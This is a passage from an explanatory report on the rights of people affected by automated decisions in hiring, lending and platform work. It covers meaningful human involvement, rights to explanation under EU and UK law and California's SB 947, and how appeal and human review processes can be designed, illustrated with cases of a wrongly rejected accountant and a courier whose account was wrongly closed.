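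Designing the system does not count either, nor does typing in the data. This is a sensible answer to Huq's point that no decision is purely a machine's, because the people who build a system do their work before anyone's case comes up and cannot change the result for one applicant.

The standard is still fairly modest. In another ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although it does not require the manager to ask the employee for an explanation. An employee whose badge reader was faulty would therefore have no appeal under these provisions.

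The guidance is not final. The ICO put it out for consultation on 31 March 2026 and intends it to inform a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the Information Commission's Office, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

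### Employers who thought a person was deciding

Organisations can make solely automated decisions without realising it. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about how they use software in hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their tools only supported hiring managers' decisions.

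The tools typically score candidates on how well they suit the job. Managers see the scores on a dashboard and choose who goes through to the next stage, so the employers reasoned that a person was deciding. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the weaker candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

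As a result, candidates for the same job can have different rights. A person considers the green candidates, so they have no right to appeal. Red candidates do have that right, but the employer has no procedure for appeals because it believes a manager rejected them. The manager looks at only some of the amber candidates, and their right to appeal may depend on whether she opened their file.

These findings come from employers who volunteered, not from an audit, and the ICO doesn't say how many were making solely automated decisions. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case the problem is more widespread than the report suggests, but that is a guess. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, so there is no dispute about human involvement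 in those cases.

The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about a candidate, or provide the safeguards and let the software decide. An employer with 5,000 applicants may find it much cheaper to review the few who complain than to read every application properly. That could suit some candidates too. Someone rejected because of a false record gains more from a chance to correct it than from a manager's careful reading of it.

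### Laws with a wider trigger

Lawmakers can avoid much of this trouble by dropping the word "solely". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person made the final choice. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must still have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

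Under this test, it doesn't matter how carefully a human considered the AI system's output. The loan applicant would qualify even if an officer had studied the system's assessment for an hour before refusing her. But Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not to a human review. Someone harmed by a system that isn't on the list gets nothing under this article, even if the decision was fully automated.

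California chose a middle course for the workplace with SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must have a human corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

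The bill does not define "solely" or "primarily", so employers have an incentive to claim that the software was only one factor among several. But in a case about these duties, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This addresses the practical weakness of the European test, under which an outsider has to work out what an employee did before clicking "approve".

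The corroboration may be weak. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes an earlier version that applied whenever an employer used an output to assist in such a decision, and that required an independent investigation. The final law applies only when the employer relies primarily on the output, and it lets the human check the output against the same data that produced it. If a faulty badge reader recorded an employee as late on six mornings, the reviewer can look at the six entries and confirm them. The law allows but doesn't require the employer to consult managers' evaluations or interview witnesses.

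SB 947 doesn't create an appeal either. Its human check comes before the employer can use the system's output, so it counts as involvement. Afterwards the worker receives a written notice with the contact details of someone who can provide more information, and may ask for a description of the data the system used about them. The law doesn't require the contact person to reconsider the decision, and it doesn't cover hiring.

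### Three hundred rejections in ten minutes

Suppose a company in the EU or the UK advertises for an accountant and receives 400 applications. A machine-learning tool from an outside supplier scores each CV and checks it against a professional register, then recommends 300 rejections. A recruiter looks down the list of names and scores and approves all the rejections in ten minutes, or two seconds each. One of the 300 is a fully qualified accountant whose certificate the register wrongly shows as expired.

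His rejection is a decision because the tool evaluated him. It is significant because recruitment is one of the GDPR recital's two examples, and the ICO's list includes employment opportunities. The company would find it hard to argue that the tool only enforced a fixed rule, such as no interview without a valid certificate, because the tool calculates scores from whole CVs. That would still be its best argument, and the ICO accepts that some employers use software to filter by criteria they have set in advance.

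The recruiter's involvement almost certainly fails the British test. She had the authority to change any of the results, but she could not have considered the data behind any of them in two seconds. Her approvals resemble the red rejections in the ICO's case study, and the Amsterdam court would probably have called them symbolic too. So the accountant is entitled to a human review under both British and EU law. If the recruiter had changed the results for five candidates, the company could show that she had real influence over those five decisions. That would not help it with the other 295, because the ICO applies its criteria to each decision separately.

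The SCHUFA ruling supports the same answer for a different reason. If a low score leads to rejection in almost every case, producing the score may itself be the decision. But SCHUFA passed its scores to lenders who made their own decisions about loans. A supplier that only runs a tool on the company's behalf would be in a different position, and the company would be responsible for both the score and the rejection. That is better for the accountant, because the company, unlike the supplier, can interview him.

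Article 86 would cover him if he applied in the EU, whether or not the recruiter's ten minutes counted as involvement. The explanation should tell him that the register counted against him, but he could not use Article 86 to make the company reconsider. SB 947 would not help an applicant in California, because it does not apply to hiring. If the 300 had been employees facing dismissal, the company might argue that the recruiter's approval meant it had relied primarily, not solely, on the AI. It would then have to prove that she had corroborated the decisions, which she could hardly have done in two seconds per person.

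Now suppose the recruiter spends ten minutes on every candidate, or 50 hours in all. She reads the accountant's CV carefully, checks the register herself, finds the same false entry and rejects him. Her involvement is now meaningful, so he loses the right to a human review under the GDPR in both the EU and the UK. In the EU he could still get an explanation under Article 86 and discover the mistake in the register, but neither law would require the company to reopen his application.

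## What a person needs to be told in order to appeal

The accountant whose certificate the register wrongly shows as expired cannot use his right to a human review until he knows that the company has made a decision, that software made it, what it relied on and where he can object. If the company never replies, he may still be waiting for an answer months after the software rejected him. If he knows that software rejected him but not that it relied on the register, he will probably send more references, which will not correct the register.

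Finding out where to object can also be hard when several organisations are involved. In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority issued two decisions on a complaint about a refused loan. The applicant worked for Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, and had applied through a portal for a BancoPosta loan, but the lender was Deutsche Bank. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) concludes from the case that an applicant first has to know who made the decision and who holds the file.

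### Describing the system and explaining the decision

A lender can explain how its system works in general ("We look at income, debts and payment history, and income counts for most") or why it refused a particular person ("Your file shows a missed payment in March"). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls these global and local explanations and points out that they can conflict. A model may give income half the weight across all applicants, while credit history decides one applicant's case. If she reads only the general explanation, she will send in her payslips, which don't address the reason she was refused.

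The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which could mean the method of calculation, the reasons for a particular result, or both. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, thought in the SCHUFA case that it meant both. National courts have sometimes accepted less. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the weights it used across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

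### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, so it could hardly explain the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything further.

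The Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged this decision, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

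The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that they can understand which of their data it used. The company must do this even if the system is complex. The judges tied the right to an explanation closely to the right to appeal, because people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it.

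Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard, since most people could not follow them. The CJEU suggested that a court might accept a simpler explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, CK might have been told that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

The judges treated CK's right to check whether her data is correct as separate from her right to an explanation. The two rights come from different parts of Article 15, so she may have to ask for both her data and an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet had given the operator a different score from the one it sent her, she was entitled to see that score and learn how the company had arrived at it.

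The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling is a real gain for applicants, but CK got it more than five years after she had won in the Federal Administrative Court.

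Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since ruled similarly. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that in October 2026 the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. The court sent four cases back to Dresden, where judges must decide how much SCHUFA has to disclose about its scores. The weights alone would describe the scoring only in general terms, so the loan applicant would also need to know what her own file contained.

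### What the newer EU laws add

According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the AI Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer would therefore have to disclose whether its system ranked the candidates or only checked their certificates, and the main reasons for the rejection. The article doesn't expressly require the employer to show a candidate the data it used.

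BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, wants official guidelines to fill in the details. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation should include the specific data used and how it led to the outcome. It also wants companies to explain without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they think they don't owe an explanation. People may get little from the article for now, because under *Article 113* of the Act, the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind do not apply until 2 December 2027.

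Borrowers may have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead of Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that this rules out credit scoring, because the directive has its own right to an explanation. Under the directive, the lender must explain the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. This right applies whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing, so an applicant could get an explanation even if a loan officer had read her file closely. In France, refused borrowers have been able to ask for an explanation and a human re-examination since 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026).

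### Why an explanation may not reveal a mistake

A lender with a complicated model often needs extra software to work out what drove a particular result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the common methods for doing this are poorly suited to appeals. Researchers have mostly worked on recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better decision. Advice such as "Pay on time for a year and apply again" doesn't help a loan applicant who did pay on time.

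The paper examines three methods:

- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the person's data that would have reversed the decision.
- LIME tries the model on many slightly altered versions of the person's data and estimates how far each factor pushed the result up or down.
- Anchors looks for a few facts about the person that are enough to produce the same decision for nearly everyone similar.

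An applicant can check the result against common sense. In an example using 1,000 German credit records, a model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake may be in approving 1,382, so the applicant still has no evidence that her own refusal was wrong.

This case is extreme because the researchers chose the smallest such change they could find, and the model was right only 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. But the argument also holds for better models, because an explanation can accurately describe a wrong decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by properties such as faithfulness to the model, robustness and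 complexity. A method could do well on all of these and still give an applicant no grounds for appeal.

Explanations can still help someone whose data is wrong. If the lender tells the loan applicant that it would have approved her without the missed payment on her record, she will see at once that the record is wrong. But several changes might have reversed the decision, and the software may report another, such as asking for a smaller loan. She would then probably borrow less and never find out about the false entry.

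### When equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce different models. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 100 applicants, and each judges 80 correctly. If the models make no mistakes in common, they disagree about 40 people, and their accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer one to the other.

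Suppose a lender trains ten such models and runs one applicant's data through all of them. Seven refuse her and three approve her. If her data justifies a loan, the seven are wrong, and otherwise the three are. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that the chance of error is at least the share of models in the minority. If all ten models refuse her, that minimum is zero and the test doesn't help her.

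The paper counts this kind of disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, which seems too strong. The 30% figure applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows its answer. Once the lender's model has refused her, she knows it is one of the seven, and they may well be right. The disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to review her file, but only weak grounds for giving her the loan.

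The calculation also assumes that her data is correct. If her file lists a missed payment by mistake, all ten models might wrongly refuse her.

### Four things to give an applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues would give people:

1. information about how far equally good models disagree about their case;
2. the personal data that the system used;
3. a limited chance to test the model with different data, which the paper calls "what-if access"; and
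4. a chance to submit relevant facts that the system did not consider.

People can appeal more effectively if they can both see their data and test the model. For example, a loan applicant could find a missed payment on her record and check whether the model would approve her without it. If it would, and she can prove that she paid, she has a very strong case. She doesn't have to criticise the model, and the lender can hardly reject her appeal without doubting its own software.

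An applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital needs the chance to submit new facts. Her data is correct, so she has to persuade the lender that her illness matters more than the missed payment. The paper accepts that this is difficult in practice, since the model usually can't account for a fact it wasn't built to use, and the two sides may have to negotiate.

According to the paper, people in the EU arguably already have rights to the data, to what-if access and to disclosure of disagreement between models. This is convincing for the data, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirms they can see. What-if access goes further than the judges did. They suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but did not require it. The case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker still, because it relies partly on a recital about reducing the risk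 of errors.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

A lender might worry that applicants will use what-if access to find out which answers get a loan and then lie. The risk depends on where the information comes from. An applicant can invent a higher income if nobody checks it, but she can't change a credit agency's record of her payments. The lender can also limit the number of tests and ask for proof of any correction. Showing people their own data without what-if access carries much less risk.

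Secrecy is a stronger objection to what-if access, because a competitor could learn a lot about a model by testing it thousands of times. A low limit on tests would also reduce this risk. But applicants have little use for most of what companies want to protect. Górski argues that even the source code and exact weights would not show people what to do about a refusal. He wants lenders to justify decisions more like a judge does, by stating the facts of the case and the rules that apply to them. A lender could do this without publishing its formula.

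Cost matters most for the disagreement test, because the lender would have to train several models, all of which should meet the same standards of fairness and accountability, and its staff would need time to consider any new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without this information, and that an organisation which can't support appeals perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is a good argument for disclosing personal data, which the lender already has and could include in a letter for very little money. The extra models would cost much more and would not have revealed the false missed payment, so the reply is a poor argument for requiring them.

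### Three refusal letters

Suppose the lender sends the loan applicant a generic letter: "We are sorry, but your application did not meet our lending criteria." She can't tell why she was refused, or whether software or a loan officer made the decision. If she asks the lender to reconsider, a reviewer who opens the same file will see the same missed payment. Her best option is to request her data, if she knows she can. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to specific reasons for the refusal.

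A letter that lists factors is better: "Our automated system refused your application. The main factors were your income, your payment history and the amount you requested." She now knows that software decided, so she can ask for a human review. She may also wonder why her payment history counted against her and ask the credit agency for her file. But her appeal depends on guessing the right factor, and she might just as easily decide that her income was the problem and send in her payslips.

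The lender could instead tell her which data led to the refusal: "Our automated system refused your application because your credit file shows a missed payment in March. Without that entry, it would have approved you. If the entry is wrong, send your evidence to our appeals team and ask the credit agency to correct your file." She can then send her bank statement right away, and the reviewer only has to compare it with the file.

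This letter would help less if the applicant's data is correct. The applicant who was in hospital would know what she had to explain, but not whether the lender would consider her illness. An applicant with too much debt for her income could check both figures and find them accurate. To argue that the lender's limit is unfair, she would need to know why the lender chose it.

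## How an appeal route works, step by step

The loan applicant who gets the third letter knows what evidence to send and where. Whether she then gets her loan depends on how the lender handles appeals. Several steps in an appeal matter more to someone who has lost an income, so a courier's case is a better example of them.

Suppose a delivery app in the UK closes a courier's account one Monday. Its software compared his phone's location with the app's map and concluded that he had marked three orders as delivered without going to the address. He did go there, but the map places the block of flats 300 metres from its real location. He has a photo of each bag at the customer's door. He had been earning £400 a week through the app, and nobody at the company looked at his case before the software closed the account.

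Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards for decisions like this. The company must give the courier information about the decision and let him make representations (give his side of the story), obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its guidance on automated decision-making, explains what the regulator expects for each one.

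That guidance was still a draft in mid-November. The law firm Arnold & Porter had expected a final version that summer, according to its August briefing, *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The firm doesn't expect the statutory code to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, but the guidance isn't binding.

Two European Union (EU) laws handle appeals differently. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms' moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending a user.

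The directive avoids a problem with the GDPR, under which people lose the right to a review if a human was involved before the decision. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can still ask for a review because the right also covers decisions that software only supported. But the right excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which could leave out some self-employed couriers.

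### Filing the appeal

Under the ICO's draft, the company must explain how to appeal, and should do so when it gives the decision, so the natural place for the link is the message that closes the courier's account. The form must work for someone who can no longer log in, which a company may overlook if all its support pages are inside the app. A good form lets the courier attach photos and write more than, say, 200 characters. It also gives him a dated receipt, in case he later has to prove when the company's time to reply began.

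He shouldn't have to name the right he is using. The ICO points out that people who challenge a decision may be making representations, asking for human intervention and contesting the decision all at once. A company that has separate forms for "comments" and "reviews" will miss some valid appeals.

The draft sets no deadline for filing, so a company could try to impose a short one. Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. That seems a sensible minimum elsewhere, since someone who has just lost his income may need a few weeks to get advice or find his records. The DSA also requires platforms to offer a point of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, according to Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. That would help a user who can't get the form to work, though the person who answers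 need not have power over the decision.

Some people won't appeal because they fear the consequences. A courier who still has his account may hesitate to dispute a pay deduction if he thinks the app will then send him fewer orders. The directive requires member states to protect workers from adverse treatment after a complaint. If a worker can show facts suggesting that the platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason. Article 22C contains no such protection.

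### While the courier waits

None of the three laws requires the company to reopen the account during the appeal. Under the ICO's draft, the company must act on his request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. It can take another two months if the request is complex or he has made several, but it must tell him so within the first month and explain why. He could lose about £1,700 in one month and £5,200 in three. The directive gives platforms two weeks to reply, which would cost him £800.

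Even a short account suspension can be serious. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, sometimes temporarily over suspected fraud. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, explains that these decisions significantly affected drivers because they could not earn while their accounts were blocked. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website.

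Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. She made the proposal in a comment on the draft rules for Colorado's law on automated decisions, filed on 24 October 2026, and summarises the comment in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. She presents the protection as an addition to the rules, not an existing requirement in Colorado.

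Some of the couriers the software accuses really are stealing food, and if every appeal reopened an account, they would appeal at once to gain another month. The company could instead have a person take a first look within two days and reopen the account unless the evidence of fraud still seems strong. It could also let the courier work in the meantime but hold back payment for the disputed orders. The case for continuing to pay welfare benefits until someone has heard the claimant, as the Supreme Court required in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, is stronger because she may have nothing else to live on. Suspending a refusal would not help the loan applicant, because she still wouldn't have the loan.

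### Who reviews the decision

The ICO says the company must ensure that the review could change the decision. It also says the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and training in the system's limits, as with human involvement before a decision. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects organisations to do in order to comply. A company that gives its reviewers little training would therefore be ignoring the regulator's advice, but the courier might struggle to show that this alone broke the law.

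Training and authority don't help a reviewer much if she has only ninety seconds per case. The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for organisations that use AI, adds that reviewers need a manageable caseload, independence and some influence over senior decisions. At a company with a poor process, the courier's appeal goes to an outside contractor whose staff can uphold an account closure themselves but must ask a manager before reversing one. At a company with a better process, the reviewer can reopen the account that afternoon, and her performance rating doesn't suffer if she often disagrees with the software.

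The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, to give them authority to override decisions, and not to dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. These rules are for staff who oversee and evaluate the systems, but the article on appeals, headed "Human review", doesn't expressly require a human to answer the worker's request. A court would probably read that requirement into the article, given its heading and the rule that only a human may close an account, but it would be better if national laws made it explicit.

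The DSA's wording is looser still. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this lets staff supervise the process at a high level without examining each complaint, and warns that examining each one could take an enormous amount of labour. That reading fits the word "supervision" but sits badly with the ban on solely automated decisions, because if nobody looks at a complaint, it is hard to see what besides automation decided it. High-level supervision may be good enough for a deleted comment, but it is a poor safeguard for someone who earns a living through their account.

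### Why spot checks do not count

The ICO does not accept a company's routine spot checks, such as a manager checking 5% of account closures every week, as a substitute for human intervention. Human intervention is a right that a person chooses to use after learning about the decision, and the people affected do not request spot checks.

The courier's case shows why this matters. A manager who picked his file in a spot check would have the same data as the software, which showed three deliveries 300 metres from the address on the map. She would reasonably agree with the closure, because he hadn't yet had a chance to send his photos. Spot checks can still help the company estimate how often the software is wrong, including about people who never appeal, but they can't replace a hearing for those who do.

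### What the reviewer sees

The ICO expects companies to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and to require her to consider them alongside any evidence the person sends. In the courier's case, that means the raw location data as well as his photos. She can't discover that the map is wrong if her screen shows only "Fraud risk: 96%" and two buttons, but she will probably see the error within a minute or two if she can compare his route with another map.

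The courier should also see the location data before the review ends. Without it, he may assume the customers complained and send in his excellent ratings, when the real problem is the map. Thornhill asks for timely access to the supporting information for this sort of reason. A careful company would also let him respond if the reviewer finds something new, such as a customer's message that an order never arrived. Otherwise the reviewer might reject his appeal for a reason he never had a chance to answer.

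It is less clear whether she should see the software's conclusion before she looks at the evidence. Showing it first saves time, and she needs to know what she is reviewing. But seeing a score of 96% may also persuade her before she has opened any photos. The ICO's checklist names automation bias as one cause of meaningless review, and suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Neither the checklist nor the draft guidance specifies whether a reviewer should see the conclusion or the evidence first.

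Hiding the score has a limited effect, because the reviewer knows from the appeal itself that the software decided against the courier. The company could also add some files that the software had cleared to her queue, so that she can't assume every case is a suspected fraud, but this takes extra staff time. A quicker method is to have her look at the evidence and write down a provisional view before she opens the score and the software's reasons. She can then still use anything the software detected that she missed. This seems the better default for disputes about facts, although at a company with thousands of simple appeals it may slow reviewers down for little gain.

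### The answer and the record behind it

A courier who is told "We have carefully reviewed your account and our decision is final" can't tell whether anyone opened his photos. The directive requires a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The DSA requires a reasoned decision, and the platform must also tell the user about outside dispute bodies and other ways to seek redress. The ICO's draft gives detailed guidance on explaining the original decision but doesn't specify what the reply to an appeal must contain. A useful reply would address the evidence the courier sent: "Your photos show the correct entrance, and our map has the building in the wrong place." If the company still refuses, he can use its reasons to decide whether to take the case further.

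Polite letters are easy to generate, so a reply alone doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the decision. Thornhill therefore asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. The ICO also advises companies to record how the human reviewed the decision, and its checklist includes a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. A log showing which files the reviewer opened, with two sentences in her own words, would be far more convincing than a tick next to "evidence considered", which proves very little.

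Such a record could have spared the Uber drivers in Amsterdam much of the argument over whether the company's reviews were more than symbolic. But a reviewer who knows about the log can open every file without reading any of them. The record also helps only if someone outside the company can obtain it, and the company could withhold it if no one had the power to compel disclosure. The directive requires that courts be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material.

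### Correction and compensation

If the reviewer accepts the photos, the company should reopen the account and delete the fraud flag. Otherwise, the software may block the courier again the next time it runs. If the company told other apps about the suspected fraud, it should correct that too.

The DSA is the clearest of the three on what a successful appeal must achieve. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the measure, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Article 22C requires only that he can obtain a review and contest the decision, although a company that accepts his evidence and keeps the account closed would find that hard to defend.

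Reopening the account doesn't give him back the wages he lost. Article 22C doesn't mention compensation, so he might have to bring a separate legal claim, which may cost more than £1,700. The directive requires a platform to correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights and, where correction isn't possible, to offer adequate compensation. The better reading is that restoring access can't correct a lost fortnight, though a platform might argue that reopening the account is all the correction it owes. The directive also separately requires member states to provide a right to redress, including compensation.

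This rule has two other problems. First, it applies only when a decision infringes the worker's rights, and a mistaken decision doesn't always do that. If the contract allows the platform to close accounts on reasonable suspicion, the platform may argue that the map made its suspicion reasonable. Second, the platform must correct the decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Read literally, that means the original closure, though the drafters may have meant the decision on the appeal. On the literal reading, a courier who appeals on the tenth day could get an on-time reply ten days after the correction deadline. National laws can fix this, for example by requiring correction within a few days of a successful appeal.

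### Taking the case outside the company

If the company rejects his appeal, the courier can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court. Complaining to the regulator is free, but he may wait a long time for a ruling. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that campaigners threatened the regulator with legal action in June for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints. It also reports that critics compared the regulator's new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

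Article 21 of the DSA provides an intermediate step. Users can take a dispute to a certified body that is independent of the platform and normally has 90 days to decide. The body can't impose a binding settlement, so the platform may ignore its decision. The directive requires "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" but lets member states decide its form.

Some people would prefer an independent reviewer from the start. Abiri wants an impartial second look, which makes sense because an employee who reverses a decision is telling her employer that it made a mistake. But it is hard for a company to create an independent reviewer itself. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that the company set up to hear content disputes, and concludes that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but do not justify its holding so much power.

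The courier does better to start with an internal reviewer. She has the location data, she can call the team that maintains the map, and she can reopen the account the same day. An outside body would have to request all of this from the company. The outside body becomes more useful if he loses the internal review, or if he objects to the rule itself, such as one that treats any delivery more than 50 metres from the pin as fraud. Few internal reviewers could change that rule. The best arrangement is therefore a quick internal review, followed by an appeal to an outside body that receives the reviewer's record and can make a binding decision. None of these laws sets out that whole sequence.

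### Repairing the system

If the reviewer only reopens the account, the software will flag the next courier who delivers to the same flats. The reviewer needs a way to report the wrong location, and somebody has to be responsible for correcting it.

The ICO advises companies to monitor the outcomes of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, can be too coarse to reveal a fault. Suppose the app closes 1,000 accounts in a year, 60 couriers appeal and 12 win, an overturn rate of 20%. That rate might not alarm anybody, but if nine of the 12 delivered to the same building, sorting the appeals by address would make the cause obvious. The company should then check the 940 couriers who didn't appeal, because some of them probably lost their accounts for the same reason.

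A low overturn rate may also mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers agree with whatever it decides. Reviewers make mistakes too, and the ICO warns in its checklist that these can affect the system's later decisions. It therefore tells organisations to have a way to re-examine reviewers' decisions, for instance if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

The directive goes further by requiring a platform whose decision infringes a worker's rights to take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. An error such as a wrong map could go uncorrected for two years between evaluations, so they can't replace a routine check of each month's appeals.

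### Appealing alone or as a group

The nine couriers may never learn about each other, because each sees only their own closed account and rejected delivery. A union that handled all nine appeals would soon notice the address. The directive lets representatives request a review on a worker's behalf, where national law or practice allows it, and take part in legal proceedings for one worker or several. Representatives of self-employed workers can use the review right only for data protection matters.

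The Uber fine shows that people can get a regulator to act by complaining as a group. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted to the French regulator, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine and denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to the Reuters report on Euronext's website.

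The association first complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. No courier can wait six years to get an account back, and a fine doesn't pay drivers for the work they missed. The group complaint was better suited to changing Uber's practice than to deciding who deserved to be reinstated. Some of the suspected drivers may have committed fraud, and a ruling that software shouldn't have made the decision alone doesn't establish which ones, so each of them would still need someone to look at his file.

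## How often human review corrects machine errors

A right to appeal corrects a mistake only if the person affected appeals and the reviewer notices the mistake. Experiments can measure how well people notice mistakes because the researchers know the right answers. Records of real appeals show how many people appeal and how often they win, but not how often they should have won.

Most experiments also test a different task from an appeal. People check an algorithm's advice before they decide, which is human involvement in the original decision. They receive no new evidence from the person affected, such as a bank statement or a photo of a delivered bag. The results are therefore an imperfect guide to appeals.

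### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He thought the policies could also do harm, since an agency could adopt a faulty algorithm and defend it by pointing to the employee who checks it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

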